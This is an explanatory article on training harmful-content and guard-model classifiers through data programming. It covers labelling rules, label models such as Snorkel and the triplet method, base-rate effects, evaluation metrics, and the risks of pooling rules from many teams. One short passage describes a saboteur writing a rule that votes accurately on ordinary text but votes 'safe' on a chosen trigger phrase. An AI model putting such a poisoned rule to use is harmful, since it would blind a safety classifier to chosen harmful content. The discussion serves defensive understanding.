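# Training safety classifiers on labelling rules pooled from many teams

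## Labelling rules, weak supervision and safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Social media companies run these classifiers on posts. AI companies run them on users' prompts and the AI's answers, and classifiers used this way are called guard models. Classifiers normally learn from examples already labelled with the right answer, and these are hard to get for harmful content.

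Data programming is one way to deal with a shortage of labelled examples. Subject experts write short programs, called labelling rules, that each label an example "harmful" or "safe", or abstain. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is and combines their labels, and the classifier trains on the result. Rules can come from one team or many. Many teams together know more about harm than one does, but they may also contradict one another, copy one another, leave their rules unexplained or add a rule designed to do damage. Whether the classifier can be trusted depends on how each step of the pipeline handles such rules.

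### What a safety classifier does

A classifier's score has no effect until someone sets a threshold and decides what happens above it. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its model Claude Fable 5. When the biology classifier fires, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to someone building a weapon (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Large social media platforms often sort posts by score, removing some automatically and sending others to human reviewers. Screening can also cover a whole conversation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues have Claude assess each conversation after it responds and give a priority score for human review.

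At any threshold, a classifier flags some harmless texts (false positives), such as a patient's question about lab results, and misses some harmful ones (false negatives). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

### Why careful labels are scarce

Labels that come from careful human judgement are called gold labels. The first obstacle to collecting them is the base rate, the share of all examples that are truly harmful. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI built an early moderation classifier. They found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. At the self-harm rate, reviewers would have to read about 2.5 million randomly chosen prompts to collect 1,000 examples.

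Newer figures are of the same order. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content on Facebook, a comparatively common category, at 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026.

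Definitions also change, which can make old labels wrong. Engadget reports in *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* that Meta rewrote its hate speech policies to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, so a post that reviewers had correctly marked as a violation could become permitted. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then spent several weeks revising the written rules for what its classifier should catch. It produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

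*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) lists cognitive and emotional overload among the limits on human reviewers, and less exposure to graphic material among the benefits of better tools. Specialists cost more and do not always agree. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, they reached the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time. Vague instructions add to the disagreement because annotators fall back on their own judgement, and Markov and colleagues found that the inconsistent labels confuse the model.

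### A labelling rule from a real project

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into the rarity problem when it built a classifier for injuries in fiction. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted to stop a story-writing model from adding any sentence in which a person or animal gets hurt. Injuries were uncommon in their archive of fan fiction, so they wrote heuristics to find them. One matched text that contained "sliced" and a weapon word such as "sword", but no food words such as "bread".

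As a labelling rule, that heuristic votes "harmful" when all three conditions hold and abstains otherwise. Abstaining differs from voting "safe" because it gives no evidence either way. A passage without the word "sliced" may still describe a gunshot wound. The rule can also vote "harmful" wrongly, as it does for "His sword sliced the air", which meets all three conditions but describes no injury.

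Redwood used its heuristics to choose which passages people would label, not to assign the labels. The team picked passages whose last sentence matched a heuristic, replaced that sentence with a machine-written one and had human labellers judge the new version. A match therefore made an injury more likely but not certain. The labellers marked 10% of the resulting training set as injurious, against 2.4% of a later test set that Redwood drew without selecting for injury. The comparison is rough, because the early sampling was more ad hoc in other ways too. The heuristics saved much searching, but people still had to label all 166,210 training passages.

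Data programming uses the rules' votes as training labels in place of human labels, even though some of the votes are wrong. Training on cheap, noisy labels of any kind is called weak supervision, and data programming is the form in which the labels come from rules.

### From votes to a trained classifier

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) describes the process in three stages. First, the rules vote on a large set of unlabelled examples, which gives a grid with one row per example and one column per rule. Then a label model estimates each rule's accuracy and combines the votes in each row into a single probability. Finally, an end classifier, the model that will go into use, trains on the examples and their probabilities.

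In an invented example, "harmful" means "describes an injury", and there are three rules. The weapon rule is Redwood's heuristic, the food rule votes "safe" when it finds a food word, and the blood rule votes "harmful" when it finds the word "blood". The label model estimates their accuracies at 90%, 70% and 80% respectively. It assumes that their errors are independent and that a text is equally likely to be harmful or safe before any rule votes.

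| Message | Weapon rule | Food rule | Blood rule | Merged probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His sword sliced her arm, and blood ran to the floor. | harmful | abstains | harmful | 0.97 |
| She sliced the bread and called the children in. | abstains | safe | abstains | 0.30 |
| He sliced his thumb along with the bread and got blood on the counter. | abstains | safe | harmful | 0.63 |
| He fell on the stairs and broke his wrist. | abstains | abstains | abstains | no label |

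A simple majority vote on the third message would end in a tie. The label model slightly favours "harmful" because it estimates that the blood rule is more accurate than the food rule. It has no gold labels, so it infers these accuracies from how often the rules agree and disagree across all the messages.

The end classifier then trains on the 0.63 directly, counting the message as 63% a harmful example and 37% a safe one. This second model is useful because it takes the message's words as input, whereas the label model uses only the rules' votes. After enough examples, it may learn that "stabbed", "screamed" and "bandage" appear with injuries, and so give a sensible score to the broken wrist in the last row, which no rule matched. Ratner and colleagues describe rules as tending to be precise but narrow, and they intend the third stage to broaden coverage. They still assume a small set of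 gold labels for development and another, held out, for testing.

Two measures, coverage and conflict, describe a set of rules before training starts. A rule's coverage is the share of examples on which it votes, and a set's coverage is the share on which at least one of its rules votes. Here the weapon rule covers one message out of four, and the whole set covers three. Conflict is the share of examples that receive opposing votes, which here is one in four.

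A set of labelling rules can have a low overall conflict rate simply because its rules rarely vote on the same examples. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, report figures for several text-mining projects. In a project on news articles, 40 rules covered 29% of the examples and conflicted on 0.15%. In one on drug-related genetics, seven rules covered under 8% of the examples. Two or more rules voted on only 0.35%, and they conflicted on 0.32%, which is nearly all of the examples where they overlapped. Each set also came from a single project, so the low conflict rates are a poor guide to how often rules from unconnected teams would conflict.

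### How to score a detector

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags. Precision in particular suffers when harmful examples are rare. At a base rate of 0.05%, 100,000 messages include 50 harmful ones. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the safe messages would flag 45 harmful messages and about 1,000 safe ones, for a precision of roughly 4%. Accuracy is misleading here because a classifier that never flags anything would be right 99.95% of the time.

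How much precision a detector needs depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Redwood set a low threshold, so its filter rejected anything scoring above about 0.2%. On the test set, its final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, a recall of 99.9%, but rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, which works out to a precision near 9%. That is tolerable for a story generator, which can draw another sentence, but would be unacceptable for a platform that deletes people's posts. Meta puts the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at about 91%.

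Precision and recall both depend on the threshold, so researchers often report a summary over all thresholds. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of safe examples that the classifier flags. The area under this curve, ROC AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect classifier has a ROC AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. PR AUC is the area under a curve of precision against recall. Random guessing gives a PR AUC about equal to the base rate, which is 0.0005 in the example above.

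ROC AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing test sets, but it makes a classifier look better than it is when harm is rare. PR AUC falls as harm gets rarer, so two PR AUC figures are comparable only at similar base rates. Markov and colleagues used PR AUC, and their score on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551 after they added 69,000 curated synthetic examples.

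### Where the method came from

The core statistical method is much older than this application. Doctors who question the same patient can record different answers, and often nobody knows the true one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the true answers. Their procedure starts with estimates of the true answers, uses them to estimate each observer's error rate, uses those rates to improve the estimated answers, and repeats until the estimates stabilise.

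In 2016, Ratner and colleagues replaced human labellers with programs, an approach they called data programming. Expert labellers were expensive, and the definition of what to label kept changing. Content moderation has the same problems. In data programming, the labels come from a few rules that each cover many examples, rather than from many workers who each label a few, as in crowdsourcing.

A year later, *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) presented the first complete system for this task. In a user study, subject experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel, and the models' predictive performance was on average 45.5% better than that of models trained on seven hours of hand labelling. In wider tests, Snorkel's predictive performance came within an average of 3.6% of that of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

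Those tests mostly used tasks from medicine and information extraction, where a fact such as "this chemical causes this disease" changes less than a hate speech policy does. Noisy labels can also hurt performance, as they did when Markov and colleagues added a large volume of synthetic text with automatically assigned labels to their moderation data. They already had a large, high-quality labelled set and suspected that the noise confused the model. Weak supervision probably helps most when a team has few gold labels.

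### What changes when many teams supply the rules

Pooled rules are labelling rules that several teams or organisations combine in one pipeline. Pooling is useful partly because it combines knowledge of different subjects. A gaming company knows which threats are banter and a clinician knows how patients allude to suicide, but neither is likely to know what a suspicious request about a pathogen looks like. Each can write down what it knows as a rule. Besides keyword lists, the sources of labels can include existing classifiers and language-model labellers, which are large language models prompted to judge examples.

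Labelling rules are also quick to update. When a definition changes or a new scam appears, a contributor edits a rule and the pipeline relabels everything without another round of human reading. The end classifier still needs retraining, a step that newer tools avoid. CoPE, a model built by Chakrabarti and colleagues, reads a written policy alongside the content, so it can apply a new policy without being retrained.

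Pooling can go wrong when teams define the same label differently. Redwood counted illness and death as injuries, along with anything as bad as a bruise or a cut. A team concerned with violent threats would leave out most of that, and its rules would vote "safe" on the kitchen accident in the table. Because the label model assumes that each example has one true label, it treats this difference in definitions as a labelling error.

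Copied rules are harder to detect because they agree with each other. The simplest label models assume that rules are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one rule's errors don't help predict another's. This assumption fails when a second team borrows the first team's food-word list. If the label model treats the copy as an independent rule with the same accuracy, the probability that the sliced thumb is an injury drops from 0.63 to 0.42 without any new evidence, so the model now rates a real injury as probably not one. Ratner and colleagues saw related rules often enough to let users declare near-duplicates, but that only works if someone knows the rules are related.

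A contributor may also act in bad faith. A crude saboteur would submit a rule that votes at random. A more careful one would write a rule that votes correctly on thousands of ordinary messages, so that the label model assigns it a high accuracy, but votes "safe" whenever a chosen phrase appears.

Poor documentation makes all of these problems harder to catch. Redwood's "sliced" heuristic makes sense to anyone who knows that it was written for fan fiction, to find candidates for human review. Without that note, a team running it over posts about video games would see only a rule that votes "harmful", and could not tell whether its votes reflected a different definition of harm, a mistake or an attack.

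## How rule accuracies are estimated without true labels

A label model estimates each rule's accuracy from the rules' votes alone. It can do this because accurate rules agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. The approach is still in use. *SALUS* (2026) applies it to finding wrong answers in benchmarks that test AI on writing database queries, and *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) uses Snorkel's label model to merge rules that a program generated.

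### The label matrix and the model behind it

Suppose m rules each vote on n examples. A vote is +1 for "harmful", −1 for "safe" or 0 for an abstention. The label matrix is the n-by-m grid of these votes. For instance, the message about the sliced thumb has the row (0, −1, +1), because the weapon rule abstained, the food rule voted "safe" and the blood rule voted "harmful". Each example also has a true label Y, either +1 or −1, which nobody has recorded.

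The label model is an account of how such a grid could arise. In the simplest version, which Ratner and colleagues set out in 2016, each example starts out harmful or safe with equal probability. Rule i then votes with probability βᵢ, and when it votes it is right with probability αᵢ. Given the true label, the rules vote independently of one another. The probability of a row together with a true label Y is therefore ½ multiplied by one factor per rule:

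- βᵢαᵢ if the rule's vote equals Y
- βᵢ(1 − αᵢ) if the vote is the opposite of Y
- 1 − βᵢ if the rule abstains

Anyone can read βᵢ, the rule's coverage, off the grid. The accuracy αᵢ is the unknown, and the label model finds it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the accuracies that make the observed grid most probable. Because the true labels are missing, the model adds up both possibilities for each row:

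P(row) = P(row, Y = +1) + P(row, Y = −1)

In the sliced thumb example, the food rule is 70% accurate and the blood rule is 80% accurate. This calculation omits factors that are the same for both labels. If the message is harmful, the food rule is wrong and the blood rule is right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the message is safe, the reverse is true, which has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The row contributes the sum, 0.38, to the likelihood. The merged probability that the message is harmful is 0.24/0.38, or 0.63.

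Each row's total depends on the accuracies assumed for the rules. An optimisation program adjusts these accuracies in small steps until the sum of the logs of the rows' totals stops rising.

### Why agreement reveals accuracy

High agreement between independent rules is evidence that they are accurate. Two rules that vote at random agree half the time, while two that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of examples, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%.

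Comparing two rules with each other is not enough to tell which is more accurate. If they agree on 74% of examples, their accuracies could be 90% and 80%, about 85% each, or 100% and 74%. A third rule makes it possible to tell, because whichever of the first two agrees with it more often must be more accurate.

### The triplet method

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) turns this reasoning into a formula. The derivation is simplest when every rule votes on every example and each rule is as accurate on harmful examples as on safe ones.

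Let a rule be right with probability p, and define a = 2p − 1. A perfect rule then has a = 1, a coin flip has a = 0, and a rule that is always wrong has a = −1. If v is the rule's vote and Y is the true label, the product vY is +1 when the rule is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is p − (1 − p) = a.

Now multiply the votes of two rules. Since Y is either +1 or −1, Y² is always 1, so

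v₁v₂ = (v₁Y)(v₂Y)

If the two rules make their errors independently, the average of the right-hand side is the product of the separate averages. Hence

average of v₁v₂ = a₁a₂

The left side can be computed without true labels, because it is the share of examples on which the two rules agree minus the share on which they disagree. Three rules give three such equations, which are enough to find the three unknowns.

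Suppose the true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that the a values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who sees only the votes would find that the first and second rules agree on 74% of examples, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The average products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve the first rule and dividing by the third cancels everything except a₁²:

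a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8

When a is 0.8, the accuracy is 0.9, which is correct. The same steps give 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two rules.

With real data, the averages come from a finite sample, and the division magnifies their errors when a rule is weak. Fu and colleagues prove a limit on the expected error that, for independent rules, grows with √(m/n) and with 1/a⁵, where a belongs to the weakest rule. If that rule is 60% accurate instead of 70%, a is halved and the limit is 32 times as large. The actual error may grow less, but a few nearly random rules can still make the estimates worse. In a larger pool, each rule belongs to many triplets, and Fu and colleagues take the mean or median over all of them. Using randomly chosen single triplets instead lowered their scores by 23.8 points on average.

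To handle abstentions, the method represents each rule by a pair of ±1 variables, which take opposite values when the rule votes and the same randomly chosen value when it abstains. These random choices cancel out on average. Simply replacing abstentions with random votes lowered performance by 25.6 points.

### Merging the votes

Once the label model has the accuracies, it combines the votes into a weighted total. A rule with accuracy p gets the weight log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that it is right. For the three rules above, the odds are 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and 7 to 3, so the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The total starts at the log-odds of harm before any rule has voted, which is zero if harmful and safe are equally likely. Each "harmful" vote adds its rule's weight, each "safe" vote subtracts it, and abstentions don't change the total.

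If the 90% rule votes "harmful" and the other two vote "safe", the total is 2.20 − 1.39 − 0.85, or about −0.04. The two weaker rules almost cancel the stronger one, so the probability of harm is 49%. The table gives the result for this and four other combinations, first at even odds and then for a platform where 1% of messages are harmful.

| Rules voting "harmful" | Rules voting "safe" | Probability of harm, even odds | Probability of harm, 1% base rate |
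|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 70% | none | 98.8% | 46% |
| 90%, 80% | 70% | 94% | 13% |
| 90%, 70% | 80% | 84% | 5% |
| 80%, 70% | 90% | 51% | 1% |
| 90% | 80%, 70% | 49% | 1% |

At even odds, the weighted vote never overrules the majority for these three rules, so both methods label 90.2% of examples correctly, hardly better than the best rule alone. The weights add a measure of confidence. A majority vote treats every two-to-one split alike, although the majority's chance of being right ranges from 51% to 94%.

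### What happens when harm is rare

The last column is easiest to understand by counting messages. In 100,000 messages at a 1% base rate, 1,000 are harmful, and all three rules vote "harmful" on 504 of them. All three also vote "harmful" on 0.6% of the 99,000 safe messages, which is 594. So of the 1,098 messages with three "harmful" votes, 46% are harmful. At a base rate of 0.05%, close to OpenAI's figure for signs of suicidal thoughts, the same three votes would imply only a 4% probability that a message is harmful.

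A label model that assumes balanced classes would give all 1,098 messages a 98.8% probability of harm. More than half of them are safe, so the end classifier would learn to flag similar messages with near certainty. This error would not show up in the accuracy estimates, which can still be exactly right because the symmetric triplet method uses products of votes that are the same at any base rate.

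A team that calls its rule "90% accurate" may mean that 90% of the messages the rule flags are harmful. In the label model, the figure means that the rule is right on 90% of harmful messages and 90% of safe ones. If 1% of all messages are harmful, only 8% of the messages flagged by such a rule would be harmful.

Real systems have used the balanced assumption on unbalanced data. In *Snorkel DryBell*, Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) describe a version of Snorkel at Google whose label model gives both classes equal probability "for simplicity", though they note that it could learn the proportions. In their two content classification tasks, 0.86% and 1.48% of the test examples were positive. The resulting classifiers still outperformed ones trained on the hand-labelled development sets. One reason may be that, with the accuracies held fixed, a wrong base rate shifts every example's log-odds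 by the same amount. This doesn't change how the label model ranks examples, so a different threshold can undo much of the damage. The scores would still be wrong for a platform that reads them as probabilities.

Supplying the right base rate fixes the problem, and Fu and colleagues assume by default that the user does so. In the symmetric model, the user can instead estimate the base rate from the votes, since a rule's average vote equals its a value times the average true label. But a small error in the rule's accuracy changes the estimate a lot. If the true base rate is 1% and the rule is 90% accurate, taking its accuracy to be 89.5% gives an estimate of 0.4%, and taking it to be 90.5% gives 1.6%. Estimating the base rate from a small random sample of gold labels would be safer, although at a base rate of 0.05% even 10,000 labels would contain only about five harmful messages.

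### What the estimates assume

The formulas above work because of several assumptions, and a pool of rules from unconnected teams could break any of them.

One assumption is that the rules are better than chance on average. If a is twice a rule's accuracy minus one, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% give pairwise products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% give the same products, because the minus signs cancel. In this second solution, every "harmful" vote is evidence of safety, so all the labels are flipped. Fu and colleagues choose the solution whose a values have a non-negative sum. That is right for most pools, but if the true accuracies were 10%, 20% and 70%, the method would estimate them as 90%, 80% and 30% and treat the only good rule as worse than chance.

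Knowing that one particular rule is better than chance is enough to exclude the flipped solution. A known base rate can also exclude it. If 1% of messages are harmful, a rule that always votes and is 10% accurate would flag 89% of all messages, which would be easy to notice.

The model also assumes that each example has one true label, Y, but the mathematics doesn't require Y to mean "harmful". Y is whatever hidden property best explains the rules' agreement. If most rules in a pool react mainly to swearing, the model may estimate how well each rule detects swearing and give a low accuracy to a rule that is good at detecting politely worded threats. Contributors who define harm differently cause a similar problem.

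Setting the average product equal to a₁a₂ assumes that the two rules' errors are independent. If the rules share mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and the model overrates them. Duplicated rules are the extreme case, but a much smaller overlap can matter when harm is rare. In an invented example, 50 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and two rules each catch 60% of the harmful messages and wrongly flag 2% of the safe ones. Both rules would flag about 58 of the same messages, compared with 41 if their votes were unrelated. Those 17 extra messages are the only evidence that the rules detect the same thing. If both rules wrongly flagged 17 copies of a viral joke, the resulting agreement would look like equally strong evidence.

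The assumption that a rule is equally accurate on harmful and safe examples is also less reliable when harm is rare. If 1% of examples are harmful, a rule that labels everything "safe" is right 99% of the time but detects no harmful examples. Three such rules would agree on every example, so the symmetric formula would estimate each rule's accuracy at 100%.

The symmetric method also misjudges the probability of harm when rules are less extreme. Suppose three rules each have the 60% and 2% rates above, 1% of messages are harmful, and one rule votes "harmful" while the other two vote "safe". The correct probability of harm is nearly 5%, because a "safe" vote is only weak evidence when the rule misses 40% of harmful messages. The symmetric method estimates each rule's accuracy at 98%, so it gives "safe" votes far too much weight and puts the probability at about 0.02%, even with the right base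 rate.

More flexible models give each rule a separate error rate for each true answer. Dawid and Skene's original model does this, as does Fu and colleagues' version of the triplet method that solves a quadratic equation. This version needs the base rate to estimate the accuracies as well as to merge the votes.

Finally, the simple model assumes that a rule is equally likely to abstain on harmful and safe examples. If classes are also balanced and errors symmetric, each rule must cast half its votes for "harmful" and half for "safe". But a keyword rule like the weapon rule never votes "safe". Real rules can depart far from the model. In Ratner and colleagues' project on drug-related genetics, the rules conflicted on nearly all the examples where they overlapped. Two independent rules that are better than chance can't disagree on more than half of their shared examples, so if most of these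 examples had just two votes, the simple model could not have been true. The rules may have overlapped mainly on difficult cases, where one pattern pointed to a relationship and another ruled it out.

Even so, data programming did better on that project than the earlier method, which ordered the rules and took the first vote. It raised F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by 3.6 points with hand-tuned features and 4.9 with learned ones. A label model can evidently be useful even when its assumptions are false, but it is hard to tell when. Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, point out that existing methods don't indicate how reliable their merged probabilities are, and propose intervals that can be used when the dependences between rules are unknown.

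### Training on uncertain labels

The end classifier trains on the merged probabilities using what Ratner and colleagues call a noise-aware loss. A loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction, and ordinary training minimises the average loss against the true labels. A noise-aware loss instead averages the penalty for each example over both possible labels, weighted by the label model's probabilities.

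For the sliced thumb, whose merged probability is 0.63, the loss for a classifier that gives the message a score of q is

−0.63 log(q) − 0.37 log(1 − q)

This is smallest, at 0.66, when q is 0.63. A score of 0.99 would raise it to 1.71. If the pipeline had rounded the label up to "harmful", the best score would have been 1, and the classifier would have learned to be certain about a message on which two rules disagreed. In the full version, the training program minimises

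(1/n) Σ E[loss(classifier's score, Y) | votes] + ρ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training examples, w is the list of the classifier's weights, and ρ sets a penalty on large weights that discourages overfitting. Any classifier that trains on a standard loss can use this method.

Confident labels influence the classifier more than near-ties do. Ratner and colleagues tested this effect in their 2019 Snorkel work by training the same classifiers on an unweighted average of the votes. Classifiers trained on the label model's probabilities did better on all six tasks, by between 0.5 and 5.5 points. The largest gain came in a task on chemical reactions, where weighting the rules had improved label accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points over a majority vote. This suggests that the benefit came mostly from better confidence levels, although the two comparisons used slightly different baselines.

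However, the classifier also learns any errors in those confidence levels. If the label model wrongly gives a group of messages a 98.8% probability of harm, the classifier minimizes its loss by predicting 98.8% for them too.

### The 2016 guarantee

Hand-labelling has a well-understood payoff, which is that error falls as labelled examples accumulate. Ratner and colleagues proved in 2016 that, under certain conditions, data programming has the same payoff from unlabelled examples, with a fixed set of rules. In a simplified form, the theorem covers at least 2,000 rules and a chosen error level ε. If the number of unlabelled examples is at least

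(356/ε²) × log(m/3ε)

then the classifier's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most χ + ε/(27ρ). Here χ is a limit on how far the training program falls short of the best solution to its own noise-aware problem. With 2,000 rules, an ε of 0.1 takes about 313,000 examples, and an ε of 0.05 takes about 1.35 million. Halving the error therefore needs slightly more than four times the data, which is essentially the rate for hand-labelled examples.

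The conditions are demanding:

- The votes and true labels must follow the independent model exactly, with balanced classes.
- Each rule must vote on 30% to 50% of examples and be right on 80% to 90% of its votes.
- Given the votes, the text must contain no further information about the true label.
- The classifier must be a linear model, and its training must come within χ of the best solution.

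The third condition conflicts with the main reason for training an end classifier, which is to catch messages that no rule matched, like the one about the broken wrist. Under the theorem's assumptions, the words of such a message would give no information about whether it is harmful, but in practice they often do. The Snorkel researchers describe a sentence about a drug side effect on which all 33 of their rules abstained, but which a neural network trained on the merged labels classified correctly.

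Even the detailed version of the theorem, which lowers the minimum number of rules, requires about 1,900, whereas the projects in the same paper had between 7 and 146. If every rule were 90% accurate and voted on half of all examples, the formula would still require about 400. A large pool might contain that many, but it would be hard to find 400 whose errors are all independent. The theorem's limit on excess loss can also be too loose to be useful. With ρ at 0.001 and ε at 0.1, it allows an excess loss of 3.7, while a classifier that always answers "50%" has a loss of 0.69.

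The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a project can violate them and still benefit from more unlabelled data. When Snorkel was used to extract pain reports from health records, its F1 rose by 8.1 points as the number of unlabelled documents increased from 100 to 50,000. The theorem is best read as explaining why such gains can happen, and it gives little assurance about any particular detector.

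A later result by Fu and colleagues is more informative for pooled rules because it doesn't require the label model to be exactly right. They split the classifier's excess error into three parts, which come from training on a finite sample, misestimating the label model, and the gap between the label model and reality. The first two shrink as unlabelled data accumulates, but the third stays the same size. A platform with billions of messages could therefore estimate the wrong model precisely, and more messages would not correct a mistaken base rate or errors that the rules share.

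### EM, Snorkel and triplets against majority vote

In 1979, Dawid and Skene estimated error rates with EM (expectation-maximisation), a general algorithm for fitting models in which some quantities are unobserved. When EM fits a label model, it usually starts from a majority vote. In the three-rule example, the rules that are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate match the majority on 89%, 85% and 77% of examples. The weaker rules look better than they are because each rule's own vote counts towards the majority. EM's second round of estimates is 88%, 82% and 72%, and later rounds approach the true values.

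That works because the example satisfies the model's assumptions. An and Dasgupta (2024) prove in *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* that EM can fail when the data violates those assumptions. They construct a case in which EM moves away from the model's best solution even when it starts there.

Snorkel's 2019 label model uses the same kind of likelihood as EM but can include terms for pairs of related rules. These terms make the sum over possible labels harder to compute, so Snorkel approximates it by random sampling. The Google version drops the terms and computes the sum directly. The triplet method avoids repeated optimisation. On three benchmark tasks with a simple structure, it estimated its parameters 170 times faster on average than data programming.

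Majority vote doesn't require estimating rule accuracies, so it is the natural baseline. How much a label model can improve on it depends on how many votes each example gets. When votes are sparse, there are few conflicts to resolve. Ratner and colleagues show that the gain in label accuracy is at most d² × α(1 − α), where d is the average number of votes per example and α is the rules' average accuracy. With 0.2 votes per example and 80% accuracy, perfectly weighting the rules would improve label accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. When each example gets many votes, a majority of independent rules is almost always right, so weighting helps most between these extremes. On five Snorkel tasks with 1.2 to 2.3 votes per example, the gain ranged from 0.1 to 7 points.

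The share of positive examples also seems to matter. Fu and colleagues trained end classifiers on labels from each method and compared their F1 scores on seven tasks, four of which are shown here.

| Task | Positive examples | Majority vote | Data programming | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with Bernie Sanders in TV news | 3% | 58.0 | 8.7 | 91.9 |
| Married couples in news articles | 7% | 19.3 | 44.7 | 49.6 |
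| Spam in YouTube comments | 49% | 88.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment of posts about the weather | 53% | 87.3 | 87.3 | 88.9 |

The triplet method beat majority vote by 30 to 34 points on the three of seven tasks where at most 12% of examples were positive, and by 4 points or less on the other four. This is encouraging for harm detection, where positives are even rarer. But two of those three tasks used video, and some of the gain on them may have come from modelling the links between neighbouring frames, which the triplet method also did. The data programming baseline treated each frame separately and did far worse than majority vote on the interview task.

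Google's experience supports the same conclusion. On the task with 0.86% positives, Bach and colleagues compared the label model's estimated weights with equal weights for all ten rules. The estimated weights nearly doubled the end classifier's precision but cut its recall by about a fifth, and F1 rose by 7.7%. On a separate task with 140 sources of labels, the estimated accuracies also helped engineers find poor sources they had not known about, which they then fixed or removed. A pool with many contributors would need that kind of check.

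An and Dasgupta's results are less favourable. They measured how well each method labelled the training data in ten datasets. Most of these datasets had balanced or moderately unbalanced classes, or no stated class balance.

Data programming made more errors than majority vote on seven of the ten, fewer on two and the same number on one. EM, with a single accuracy per rule, did worse than majority vote on six, better on two and the same on two. On YouTube spam, majority vote mislabelled 19% of comments, data programming 35% and EM 52%.

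That last result is hard to reconcile with the 91.8 that data programming scored on YouTube spam in Fu and colleagues' test. The studies used different versions of data programming. Fu and colleagues also tuned the settings on hand-labelled examples and evaluated the end classifier, whereas An and Dasgupta kept the default settings and evaluated the labels. A label model's performance may depend heavily on hand-labelled examples used for tuning, even though it estimates rule accuracies without them.

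The ranking changes with the measure, too. An and Dasgupta also report log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes much more than hesitant ones. Data programming had lower log loss than majority vote on seven of the ten datasets, including YouTube spam. Its labels were wrong more often, but its probabilities, which the end classifier trains on, were better.

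## How rules are collected from many teams

In the best-documented case of collecting many teams' rules for a label model, all the teams worked for Google. Bach and colleagues built Snorkel DryBell, Google's version of Snorkel, to make labelling rules out of models, databases and old code that Google already had. Public collections of spam and security rules accept contributors from many employers, so they also need a way to decide which rules to trust.

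### Pooling knowledge inside Google

Bach and colleagues sort DryBell's rules into four kinds:

- Source heuristics use facts about where an item came from, including statistics about that source.
- Content heuristics look for patterns in the item itself, such as keywords.
- Model-based rules use the predictions of models that Google developed for other purposes.
- Graph-based rules look things up in a database of entities and the relationships between them.

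An existing resource can be useful even if it can't do the task itself. In one task, detecting a particular topic, the categories in Google's general topic model were far too broad to recognise that topic. The model could still identify content that was plainly about another subject, so a rule used it to vote "no" on that content. In a second task, finding mentions of certain products, Google's Knowledge Graph provided translations of the keywords in ten languages.

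Connecting a rule to another team's model normally takes a lot of code. DryBell's templates supply most of it, so the engineer writes only the part specific to the rule. A template reads the examples, runs the rule on many machines at once and stores the votes. If the rule needs a language-processing model, the template also starts a copy of that model on each machine.

Bach and colleagues give the example of detecting content about celebrities. An engineer writes one function that selects the text for a name-recognition model and another that checks whether the model found any people. If it found none, the rule votes "not about celebrities". With this set-up, DryBell could label more than 6 million examples in under half an hour, so developers could revise a rule and quickly see the effect.

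However, a single developer wrote all the rules for each of the two content tasks. Other teams supplied the models, but that developer decided how to use them and what counted as a correct label. DryBell is therefore good evidence that one person can combine many teams' knowledge, but weaker evidence about what happens when each team writes its own rules.

### Training on signals that are too slow for live use

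Some of Google's most useful signals were too slow, expensive or private for a live classifier to use. Bach and colleagues call these signals non-servable. Examples include monthly statistics, web crawl results and the output of large internal models.

DryBell can use such signals because the rules and the final classifier can take different inputs. The rules run in advance on stored examples, with access to all the signals. The classifier then trains on the merged labels using only features that are available instantly, so it doesn't need the rules once it is live.

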